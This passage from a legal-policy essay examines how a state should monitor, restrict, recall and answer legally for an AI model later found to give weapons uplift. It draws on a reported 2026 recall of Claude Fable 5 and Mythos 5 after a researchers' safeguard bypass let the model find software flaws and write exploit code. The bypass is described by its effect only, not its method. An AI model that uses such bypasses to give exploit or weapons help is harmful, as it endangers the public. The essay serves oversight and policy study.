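|---|---|---|
| Check the report | Article 3: keep looking for risks | *Pulp Mills*, on continuous monitoring |
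| Restrict access during the check | Article 11: suspend the activity "where appropriate", if the other state asks | *Bosnia v. Serbia*, on using all means reasonably available |
| Order a fix or a recall | Article 6: end an authorisation where necessary, if the operator breaks its terms | The duty to stop a continuing breach |
| Warn other states | Articles 12 and 17: share information and give notice of emergencies | *Corfu Channel*, on warning ships about mines |
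| Retest before restoring access | Article 7: assess the risk before authorising | *Pulp Mills*, on assessment before approval |

Only the duty to stop a continuing breach applies directly to M, and State A has that duty only if it is already in breach. The court decisions concern a river, a genocide and a minefield, so they apply to M only by analogy. They would carry more weight if State A's prohibition contained a duty to prevent, because a court could then use them to interpret that duty.

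**Checking.** The institute must find out whether M gives the help described in the report, and whether that help amounts to uplift. It should run the requests on M with and without the new tool, and on other publicly available models. If a weaker model does just as well, M adds little. Article 11 has a useful procedure for warnings from other governments. The government giving the warning must send a documented explanation, based on more than vague apprehension, and the state receiving it then takes what the commentary calls a "second look". If the receiving state still sees no danger, it must give documented reasons. The request does not imply that the original assessment was dishonest, and the exchange leaves a record of what each government knew.

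**Restricting access.** Article 11 provides for suspension only on request and only while the two states are consulting. State B could not have requested one in September, because nobody had told it about the report. *Bosnia v. Serbia* is more useful here, since Serbia had to act on a serious risk without waiting for a request. A company that hosts its model could restrict access without fully suspending it. For example, it could block one function, limit that function to users whose identity it has checked, or pass risky requests to a weaker model.

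State A should also order M's maker to keep its records. Anthropic retains customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If M's maker deleted conversations after 30 days, by 12 October it had lost everything from before 12 September. If the tool came out on 1 September, nobody could now find out who had combined it with M in the first eleven days.

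**Fixing or recalling.** Article 6 lets a state end an authorisation when the operator breaks its terms, but M's maker may have kept to them all. The article also requires a new authorisation for a major change, and the commentary's examples include large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. That would cover a company that built the tool into M, but not obviously a case where strangers published the tool and users connected it themselves. State A can avoid the problem by writing into each clearance that the institute may withdraw it when new evidence of uplift appears.

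A fix may be enough if the prohibition applies to the model as the public can use it. The company would design the fix, since the commentary says a state need not help run a private activity, only regulate it properly. But Article 16 requires the state to have emergency plans. A plan naming the official who could order M offline, and the evidence that official needed, might have let State A cut the eight days in October to a few hours.

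**Warning.** Under Article 17 a state must notify others of an emergency "without delay", which according to the commentary means immediately after learning of it. State B needs the warning because only its police can look for the user of 10 October on its territory. State A could get the account details and the conversation from the company and send them through an incident channel like the one the United States and China have agreed to open. It would not have to send the weapons instructions, because Article 14 allows a state to withhold security and industrial secrets as long as it cooperates in good faith, for example by describing the risk in general terms.

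Warning the public is riskier than warning governments, because people would learn which model and tool to try. State A could warn governments first and the public once M was offline.

No article expressly requires a retest, but putting M back on the market is much like authorising it again, and an authorisation has to rest on an assessment. The institute should try the original requests, rewordings of them and related weapons steps, all with the tool connected, because a repair that blocks only the reported requests may leave the danger in place.

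### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 recall

The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 shows how these steps can work in practice. It also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence could use. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic did not need the government's approval to release a model, so this testing was not a clearance in the sense of State A's scheme.

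Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, with the Amazon researchers' bypass, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government took a more serious view, saying that a trusted partner had found a bypass that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Officials had reportedly asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

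Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he attributed the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the rules did not require them to.

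Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It also argued that Fable gave no special help. In its later tests, three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, Amazon's method gave no uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no government test results to compare with Anthropic's.

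The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let selected organisations use Mythos again, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. In its letter, the department said it had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). So Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, because the government could choose who used it. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

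### What the repair achieved

The technical fix was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, the company says, Fable may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable's filters were already set to block many requests that were probably innocent, and Anthropic did not say how many more the new classifier blocks.

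The 99 per cent figure covers one known method. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable can still find the flaws, and that a filter built for one prompt does nothing about undiscovered methods. Anthropic expects people to find more. If State A's institute received a repair like this for M, it would have good evidence that the reported method no longer worked, but it would need to run its own tests to check for others.

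According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with an emergency order that Kessler said was based on the same centre's work. Both accounts could be true, because even strong safeguards may leave too much risk if the model's abilities are dangerous enough. Outsiders can't judge this without a published evaluation.

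### Speed, cost and evidence

State A looks slow compared with the US government in the Fable case. The US government had both models offline three days after their release, while State A took eight days after confirming the danger just to end access to M. A court could consider this when assessing what means State A had available.

The government acted quickly, but it removed two whole models over one disputed method, and restoring them took 18 days. Anthropic wrote that it was recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that allied governments that used Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems also lost access. He quotes the French politician Bruno Retailleau, who warned that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Tom's Hardware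 adds that while Fable was unavailable, a Chinese company's model had the highest score on one test among accessible models. An order to block one function for all users might have avoided most of this disruption, if Anthropic could have built the filter quickly.

The dispute over evidence arose partly because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government acts. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily other people could find the method. The first criterion is close to uplift. Such a scale would help State A's institute decide between a filter and a recall, but a government should be wary of one written by the companies it would have to restrict.

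The case is evidence of what a government can do with a hosted model, but it concerned cyber abilities and an order under American export law, so it does not indicate what international law requires.

### Powers to recall a model in the EU and the United States

The European Union has the clearer written powers. Its AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a serious risk. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

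Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They were therefore not yet in force when the United States acted against Fable.

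Under the EU procedure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. That should produce better evidence than Anthropic says it received in June, but it could take longer. The Office may still be able to act quickly, because the wording of Article 93 requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" only for a request to reduce a systemic risk. The clause on restricting and recalling a model requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The power covers only the EU market, so if State A were an EU member and State B were not, a withdrawal in Europe would not necessarily protect people in State B.

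The American order rested on export law, but its legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a statute on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm considers a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill to change this was pending in Congress.

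The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users never see Fable's parameters or code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic "releases" the technology to them. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. That reply is doubtful, according to the essay, because export rules do not treat handing over a finished program as a release merely because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

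Export law is also poorly suited to prohibiting weapons assistance. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the June order would have left Fable available to every American, including one who wanted to attack a power grid. A rule on weapons assistance has to apply to dangerous functions regardless of who uses them. State A would also be unwise to rely on a power that its courts might strike down, since the arbitrators in the *Alabama* case did not accept weak domestic law as an excuse for failing to act.

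The other American instrument, the executive order of 2 June, directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. S&P Global's summary of the order mentions no power of recall. Kessler suggested how the two instruments work together when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the scheme. That threat makes testing less voluntary than the order describes. Gold reported that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, while saying that such a process should not become the long-term default.

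### An open-weight version of M

Suppose the company had published M's parameters on 1 April instead of keeping them on its own computers. On 20 October State A could order the company to take down its download page, but everyone who already had a copy would keep it. The company could not impose on those copies a filter like the one that brought Fable back, which works because every request passes through computers that Anthropic controls or supplies with the model. It could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it, and people with the worst intentions would be the least likely to. The company would not see what users asked their own copies, so it could not tell State B who had got help on 10 October. Altered copies might also be circulating under other names.

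State A would still have to act. Article 3 of the prevention articles requires a state to minimise a risk it cannot remove. The commentary to Article 12 adds that a state's obligations continue after an activity ends if the activity leaves something dangerous behind, such as nuclear waste. Surviving copies of M are reasonably comparable to such waste, though this is again only an analogy.

Ending official distribution would help a little, because people who are only curious might not bother to look for a copy elsewhere, though a determined person would still find one. State A could order the company to stop distributing M, require websites on its territory to remove it, and ask other governments to do the same. Acting early matters more than it would for a hosted model, because nobody can retrieve copies downloaded during a delay.

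Warnings are more important when the model is open-weight, because other states cannot rely on State A to end the danger. They are also harder to give safely. State A can shut down a hosted model before telling the public, but it cannot shut down an open-weight model, and a detailed public warning would draw people who want to make weapons to it. State A would do better to give the details in confidence to governments, and to companies that can block the next step towards a weapon.

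Someone with good instructions for making a virus may still have to buy pieces of its genetic material from companies that make DNA to order, and many of these companies already compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. State A could send them the sequences connected with the weapons step that M helps with. It could also tighten its controls on laboratory equipment or, for a chemical weapon, on ingredients. These measures have a much firmer legal basis than the others, because Resolution 1540 already requires states to control listed materials, whether or not an AI model is involved.

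Such controls fail if the user already has the materials or can make them at home. They also do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no physical supplies. The best substitute there is to tell software makers which flaws the model can find, so that they can repair them before exploitation.

### Why publishing the weights calls for more care

These measures are much weaker than a recall, which is a strong reason for a state to take more care before it clears an open-weight model. Let *q* be the chance that the tests missed a serious danger, *h* the average harm per day that a dangerous model would do, and *T* the number of days it stays in use. The expected harm is *q* × *h* × *T*. State A took 35 days after the first report to end access to hosted M. If people kept using published copies for five years after such a report, *T* would be about 52 times as large, and *q* would have to be about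 52 times smaller to keep the expected harm the same.

The figure is only illustrative. The daily harm from an old model might fall as defences improve, or rise as new tools appear. The model might also matter less once newer models give everyone the same help. But even if the model's life were much shorter than five years, the gap between the two kinds of release would still be large.

The prevention articles support the argument by analogy. Under their commentary, as under the climate opinions, a state must take greater care when the hazard is graver, but it does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. State A could perhaps say that nobody foresaw the tool, but it could not say that nobody foresaw being unable to recall published parameters.

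State A and the institute could take more care in several ways. The institute could remove M's refusals before testing it, give it extra training in biology, and connect it to every relevant tool on the market. It could also refuse clearance to models that come close to the limit, since a future tool might push them over it. State A could require the company to offer M as a hosted model for six months before publishing it. In this case, that would have kept the parameters private until 1 October, so the report of 15 September would have arrived in time to stop their publication.

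Defenders of open-weight models object that no test can cover the tools of the next five years, so a strict enough standard would amount to a ban. Publication also lets independent researchers examine the model and lets people in countries without an AI industry run it without depending on a foreign company, an option the Fable episode made more attractive. Another objection is that publishing M adds little danger if an equally capable model is already public. This is a good argument when someone has tested the comparison, but using it repeatedly could gradually increase risk, as each release is used to justify a slightly more capable model.

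A court could accept these points and still find that the tests were good enough for hosting M but not for publishing it. State A might plead that a recall had become impossible. That defence has its own conditions, and it would not answer a complaint about what State A did in March.

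## Good-faith defences and what they change

Impossibility is only one way State A could plead good faith. It could argue that it acted carefully and therefore broke no duty. If that argument succeeded, it would owe State B nothing. It could concede that it did not do what the prohibition required but ask for an excuse. If excused, it might still have to pay for State B's losses. Or it could accept responsibility and ask for a milder remedy, but it would still have to stop the breach and repair the injury.

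A state meets a duty of effort by taking proper care, so if State A was careful, it has little need of an excuse. Excuses matter most under a duty of result, where care is not enough, and for the slow response in September and October, when State A may not have been careful.

### Honest mistake

The Articles on State Responsibility do not include honest mistake among the six circumstances that excuse a breach, which are consent, self-defence, countermeasures against a state that broke the law first, force majeure, distress and necessity. Mistake would be State A's most obvious excuse, because the institute believed that M gave no prohibited uplift, and by September that belief was wrong.

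An earlier draft of the rule on force majeure came closer, because it also covered an unforeseen event that made it impossible for a state "to know that its conduct was not in conformity with that obligation". A typical case would be a pilot who enters foreign airspace without realising it because the plane's instruments have failed. State A could have argued that the new tool was such an event. The Commission left those words out of the final text, so a state that did not know has to meet the ordinary conditions of force majeure or show that the primary rule makes knowledge part of the duty.

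The law of state responsibility has no general defence of mistake, so the international lawyer Marko Milanovic examined each body of law separately in *Mistakes of Fact When Using Lethal Force in International Law*, a series of essays published in January 2020. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft*, a student thesis by Regojo Montero (2022) on one of the aircraft cases below, also describes the treatment of mistakes as fragmented across four fields of law.

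Human rights law is fairly lenient towards a person who makes an honest mistake. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to set off a car bomb. The three were unarmed and there was no bomb in the car. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an honest belief, held for good reasons, can justify the use of force even if it turns out to be wrong. The court still found a breach, by ten votes to nine, because the authorities who planned the operation had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was mistaken.

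The law on self-defence between states appears stricter. In Oil Platforms (2003), the International Court of Justice held that the requirement that force be necessary for self-defence is "strict and objective". On that reading, a state that wrongly believes it is under attack cannot claim self-defence, though lawyers still disagree about mistakes that any reasonable government would have made.

### Two airliners

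On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier, and the ship's crew mistook it for a fighter. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989, but the two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

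On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials denied it for three days. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025) attributes the shooting to human error at a time of high military alert, saying that Iranian forces misidentified the aircraft and fired two missiles without the authorisation their own rules required. Yet Iran maintains its "entirely good faith position" that it breached neither of the two aviation treaties the other states rely on.

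The Chicago Convention would make a good test of the good-faith defence. Its Article 3bis requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and does not mention intent or knowledge. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain can argue that Iran breached the article simply by firing missiles at a civil aircraft in flight. Iran could reply that a state does not use weapons "against" a civil aircraft if it believes the aircraft is a hostile target.

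The four states took their claim to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, in January 2024. In March 2025 the Council rejected Iran's preliminary objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Those objections concerned earlier negotiations and Britain's right to take part, so the Council did not rule on whether a mistake can be a defence. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice, and the four states filed their written reply on 27 March 2026, according to Fakty's *Збиття літака МАУ* (2026).

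The same four states have brought a separate case against Iran, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *ICJ Asked to Open Case Against Iran over Downing of Flight*. In Canada, a court awarded more than 80 million dollars to the families of six victims, according to TRENDS MENA. Iran claims immunity from foreign courts and has gone to the International Court of Justice to challenge the Canadian law behind that award. No international court or body appears to have ruled yet on whether Iran's mistake matters.

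The two cases leave open whether an honest mistake excuses a breach, but in both the government treated payment as separate from fault. The United States paid without accepting liability, and in December 2020 Iran offered 150,000 dollars for each victim while denying that it had broken any treaty.

State A's mistake is in one respect easier to defend than those of the American and Iranian forces, because they fired the missiles themselves, whereas State A only permitted a company to offer M, which a stranger then used. But the crew of the *Vincennes* had minutes to identify an aircraft, while the institute could take as long as it liked in March. *McCann* is probably the most useful precedent for both states. State A can cite it to defend testers who honestly believed that M was safe, and State B can cite it to ask whether the clearance scheme's designers had allowed for the tests being wrong,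 for example by planning to repeat them.

### Reliance on somebody else's clearance

Many countries have no institute of their own. Suppose State C accepted the same prohibition and let M onto its market because State A had cleared it. The decision to let M in was State C's own act, though the bad test was not. Under a duty of effort, State C would have to show that it was reasonable to trust State A.

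In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held Belgium responsible for sending an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece. Belgium had acted under EU rules that assume every member state treats asylum seekers properly. The Court found that Belgium knew, or should have known, about the failures in the Greek system, which many reports had documented. By analogy, State C could rely on State A's clearance until it had reason to doubt that clearance. Published criticism of the institute's methods, or a well-known bypass that the institute had not tested, might be reason enough.

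Clearance by an international body would probably earn more trust. In the 2005 Bosphorus case, the same Court presumed that a state had respected human rights when it merely carried out its duties as a member of the European Union. To rebut that presumption, a challenger must show that the protection of rights was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case. No international body now clears AI models for its members, but if one did, its members might ask for a similar presumption.

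Trust in a company is harder to justify, because the company profits from a favourable finding. State A would have a better defence if M's maker had hidden a failed test from the institute and the institute had no reason to suspect this. That defence would last only until 15 September, when an outsider gave the institute a reason to look again.

If State B let M onto its own market because State A had cleared it, State A could also argue that State B consented to the risk. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, consent excuses only conduct within its limits. In the Commission's example, a country that lets foreign airliners cross its airspace has not agreed to flights carrying troops. Similarly, State B agreed to a model without prohibited uplift, and M no longer fit that description. Error can also make consent invalid, and even valid consent from State B would not affect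 what State A owes to other countries.

State B could be unable to plead error if it had its own reasons to doubt the clearance. In the Temple of Preah Vihear case (1962), Thailand tried to reject a map that placed a temple in Cambodia, although its officials had accepted the map about fifty years earlier. The International Court of Justice held that a state cannot plead error if it contributed to the error, could have avoided it, or had been put on notice of it. State B would be in a similar position if its own testers had warned it about M and it still recognised the clearance.

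After the event, State B could lose its claim under Article 45 by waiving it or by behaving in a way that amounts to acceptance. A few weeks of silence would not be enough. Carelessness by State B, such as its police ignoring a neighbour's report about the user's laboratory, is more likely to reduce the compensation than to end the claim, because Article 39 takes account of an injured state's contribution to its own injury.

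### Force majeure

Under Article 23, force majeure excuses a breach if an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made compliance materially impossible. A state cannot use the excuse if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. The table applies these conditions to the original case of M and to the variant in which the company published M's parameters on 1 April with State A's approval.

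| Condition | Hosted M | M with published parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An irresistible force or an unforeseen event | Doubtful: this tool was new, but some new tool was easy to foresee | Doubtful for the same reason, and everyone could foresee that copies would spread |
| Beyond State A's control | Yes for the tool, no for access to M | Yes for copies abroad |
| Compliance materially impossible | No, because the company could cut off access | Yes for recalling every copy, no for other measures |
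| Not due to State A's own conduct | Probably, if the March tests were careful | Probably not, because State A approved publication |
| Risk not accepted by State A | Depends on the wording of the prohibition | Doubtful, if State A approved publication knowing that a recall would be impossible |

For the hosted model, the plea fails because compliance was possible. State A might argue that the institute had a queue, that testing the weapons step safely was slow, or that customers would have been furious. Even if true, these facts would make compliance harder, not impossible. After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand in 1985, France promised to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but it removed both early, citing medical and family reasons. In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration that followed, the arbitrators held that the plea requires "absolute and material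 impossibility", and that it is not enough for a duty to become more burdensome.

An accident caused by neglect does not qualify either. In 1906 a bullet from a French warship at firing practice near a Chinese harbour killed an American officer, Lieutenant England. The United States called his death an avoidable accident, because the officers in charge had failed to stop firing as his ship passed, and it obtained reparation. German and French airmen who mistakenly bombed Swiss towns during the First World War had also been negligent, and their governments promised to punish them and make reparation.

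The Commission wrote that a state does not lose the excuse merely because it contributed to the situation by acting in good faith in a way that, in hindsight, it might have done differently. It loses the excuse only if its contribution was substantial. A careful clearance in March would therefore not rule out the plea, though State A would still have to prove impossibility.

With an open-weight model, State A could meet the condition of impossibility, since nobody can retrieve every copy. But its own approval would have caused that impossibility. In an arbitration between a Libyan investment company and Burundi, the arbitrators rejected a similar plea because the government's own decision had caused the supposed impossibility. State A could reply that it approved publication in the honest belief that M was harmless, and that the tool, rather than the approval, created the danger. This reply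 has some merit, but it is weak against the objection that State A knew in April that it could never reverse its decision if the tests proved wrong.

The plea would be stronger if hackers had stolen M's parameters from the company and published them, because State A would not have approved their publication. State A would then have to show that the theft was hard to foresee and that it had required the company to have reasonable security. This may be difficult to show for a model that rival governments would like to have.

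Even a successful force majeure plea would excuse State A only for failing to do what was impossible, and only while it remained impossible. State A would still have to take down the download page and warn other states. If the prohibition is a duty of effort, State A does not need the plea for the surviving copies, because the duty never required it to do the impossible.

### Necessity and the Danube dams

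Necessity excuses deliberately breaking one obligation in order to protect something more important. The timeline gives no such reason for leaving M online for eight days after 12 October. State A might have had one if its hospitals had relied on M to check prescriptions and switching it off suddenly would have put patients at risk.

The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned its part of the work, saying it threatened wetlands and Budapest's drinking water. The court accepted that customary law recognises necessity, but only in exceptional cases, and that the state pleading it is not the sole judge of whether its conditions have been met.

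Under Article 25, State A would first need an essential interest to protect. The Court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was one, and patients' lives would surely qualify. The danger to that interest must also be grave and imminent. Hungary failed this test because the harm it feared was uncertain and much of it lay far in the future. State A would need evidence that patients would come to harm within days, not just a general claim that M had become important.

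Breaking the obligation must also be the only way to protect the interest. The Court found that Hungary could have used other means, such as treating the river water or putting gravel back into the riverbed, even if they cost more. State A probably fails this condition, since the company could have blocked the dangerous function without affecting M's work for hospitals. If the company could not separate the two, State A could have kept M running for approved hospitals and closed it to the public.

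The plea also fails if State A's conduct seriously impairs an essential interest of the states to which it owes the duty. State B has an obvious interest in protecting its people from attack with a weapon that M helped to make. A court would have to weigh the interests of patients in one country against a small chance of mass death in another, and could easily decide that the risk to State B was too serious.

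Necessity is also unavailable if State A contributed substantially to the situation. Hungary asked its partner in 1983 to slow the project down, then agreed in February 1989 to speed it up, three months before it suspended the work. The Court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the danger had been real, because it had helped to bring the situation about. A government that encouraged its hospitals to depend on M without keeping a substitute ready would have contributed in a similar way. Clearing M after careful tests would be a smaller contribution.

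Finally, the prohibition itself may rule out the excuse, expressly or by implication. For example, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention undertake "never in any circumstances" to make biological weapons, which leaves a state little room to argue that its circumstances were special.

Necessity may be more useful to a government that acts too fast. If cutting off M on 16 September had broken State A's promise to keep the service available to its allies, State A could have argued that it had no other way to avert a grave danger. In 1967, Britain bombed the stranded oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* outside British territorial waters after other attempts to protect its coast from the oil had failed. Britain gave no legal justification, and no state protested. State A would still need solid evidence, because Article 25 does not cover a danger that is merely possible.

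### Stopping, promising and repairing

If no excuse applies, State A must first stop any continuing breach. The arbitrators in the Rainbow Warrior case would order a state to stop only if the wrongful act was still going on and the rule was still in force. Access to M had ended by 20 October, so State B would have little left to demand, except perhaps that State A formally withdraw the clearance to keep the company from relaunching the same version.

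State B could also ask for assurances that it will not happen again. These are appropriate when a state has good reason to fear a repetition, but they are not due in every case. After repeated demonstrations at the American embassy in Moscow in the 1960s, President Johnson told the Soviet Union that regret and compensation were "no substitute for adequate protection". In the LaGrand case (2001), American officials had failed to tell two German prisoners of their right to consular help, and the International Court of Justice accepted a programme to train officials as a sufficient general assurance. For M, a timetable for retesting and the name of an official with the power to restrict a model would be more useful to State B than an apology.

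Articles 31 and 34 require full reparation for the injury, through restitution, compensation and satisfaction. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation, as far as that is possible and not wildly disproportionate. It cannot remove the knowledge that the user in State B gained from M. Compensation covers losses that can be valued in money, such as the cost of searching for the user, decontaminating a building or treating patients. Satisfaction is for injuries that money does not repair, and may be an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology. Article 37 forbids satisfaction that humiliates the responsible state.

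Good faith does little to reduce compensation, because the amount depends on the injury and not on how blameworthy the officials were. It can affect satisfaction, where a frank admission from State A might be enough. State B can also ask for less than the law allows, and in practice an honest mistake probably matters most when State B decides how much to claim.

### When a third person does the harm

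State B must still prove that State A's breach caused the injury. Marques distinguishes factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for the conduct, from legal causation, meaning that the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The distinction is useful in M's case because a person chose to misuse M.

The user's choice to misuse a model does not automatically break the causal link between the state's conduct and the harm. If a rule exists to stop people from misusing models, a state can hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay the full 843,947 pounds that it assessed for the damage, although it had never established who laid the mines.

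Factual causation is the greater obstacle. Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not have to pay compensation because Bosnia could not show with enough certainty that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had tried to stop it. The remedy was the Court's declaration of the breach. State A could similarly argue that the user would have got the same help from a textbook or another model.

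To put a rough number on that argument, suppose M makes people *R* times as likely to succeed at a task and never makes anyone less likely to. The chance that a particular successful user would have failed without M is then 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 1.42, the central estimate in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the chance is about 30 per cent. At the top of their range, 2.62, it is about 62 per cent. To show that the user would more likely than not have failed without M, State B would need an *R* above 2. These figures only illustrate the problem, because the trial tested harmless tasks and older models. Evidence about the particular user could outweigh them. For example, records of failed attempts before 10 October would help State B a great deal.

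A court could also shift the burden of proof. In its 2022 judgment on the reparations Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that the required causal link can vary with the rule and the injury. Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, so it had a duty to prevent violence there, including by armed groups it did not control. The Court therefore required Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri had not resulted from its failure to meet that duty. State A controlled access to M and could have preserved the records, but it did not occupy State B, so applying the same approach to State A would extend it considerably. A treaty could expressly shift the burden.

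### Paying without a breach

State A may have to pay compensation even if its excuse succeeds. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on an excuse must compensate others for their material losses. The Commission thought that it should in some cases, since a state could otherwise protect its own interests at the expense of an innocent one. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary accepted that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. The Article sets no amount and leaves the states to agree on one.

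Oddly, State B might have a claim for its losses if necessity excused State A's delay in October, but it could not rely on Article 27 if State A had taken proper care and so had not breached the prohibition.

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) recognise that accidents can cause serious harm abroad even when a state has fully met its duty of prevention, and say that victims should not have to bear the loss. The operator pays first, without anyone having to prove fault, though the law may cap what it owes. If the operator cannot cover the damage, funds from the industry or the state should make up the difference. The Commission did not fix the state's share because it meant the scheme to be a general one for activities that no specific agreement covers.

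The Commission took almost three decades to reach this position. Pemmaraju, who led the last part of the work, recounts that an earlier rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, first wanted states to be strictly liable. Others objected that the activities were lawful. In 1989 Barbosa proposed that a state should answer for an activity only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the risk, which is close to constructive knowledge. A later version presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise. Many developing countries opposed the presumption because foreign companies ran dangerous plants on their territory and understood the risks far better than their governments did. They had in mind the gas leak at Bhopal in India, at a plant that an American corporation controlled. A small country that hosts a foreign company's AI model could make the same objection.

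The 2006 principles are not binding, and the Commission did not claim that they reflect customary law. Like the 2001 prevention articles, they cover only harm through physical consequences, so they could guide rules for M but do not govern it. They suit a hosted system quite well, because the company controls M, earns money from it and can buy insurance. If M's parameters are published, the person in control of a copy may be the user who causes the harm, and that person is unlikely to have insurance. A scheme for AI would have to make the original developer pay, or collect contributions to a fund before publication.

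### Leniency and its price

Treaty bodies have tended to treat states leniently when they reported their own failures, and there is a sound argument for doing so deliberately. A government that discovers a danger in a model it has cleared can report it or keep quiet. Suppose it cares only about how severe the legal consequences are. If outsiders would uncover the failure with probability *r*, and the consequences would then have severity *D*, the government will report only if the consequences of reporting are less severe than *r* × *D*. If *r* is 30 per cent, they have to be less than 30 per cent as severe as the consequences of being caught. When failures are hard to detect from outside, as they are with secret evaluations, the reduction for reporting has to be large.

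Critics answer that treating governments leniently when they wrongly clear a model gives them less reason to test it well. Good tests cost money up front, whereas a mild rebuke comes months later, if at all. A government can also wait until exposure is certain and then present its confession as voluntary. And if leniency depends on good faith, almost every government will claim it, and few outsiders will be able to disprove the claim.

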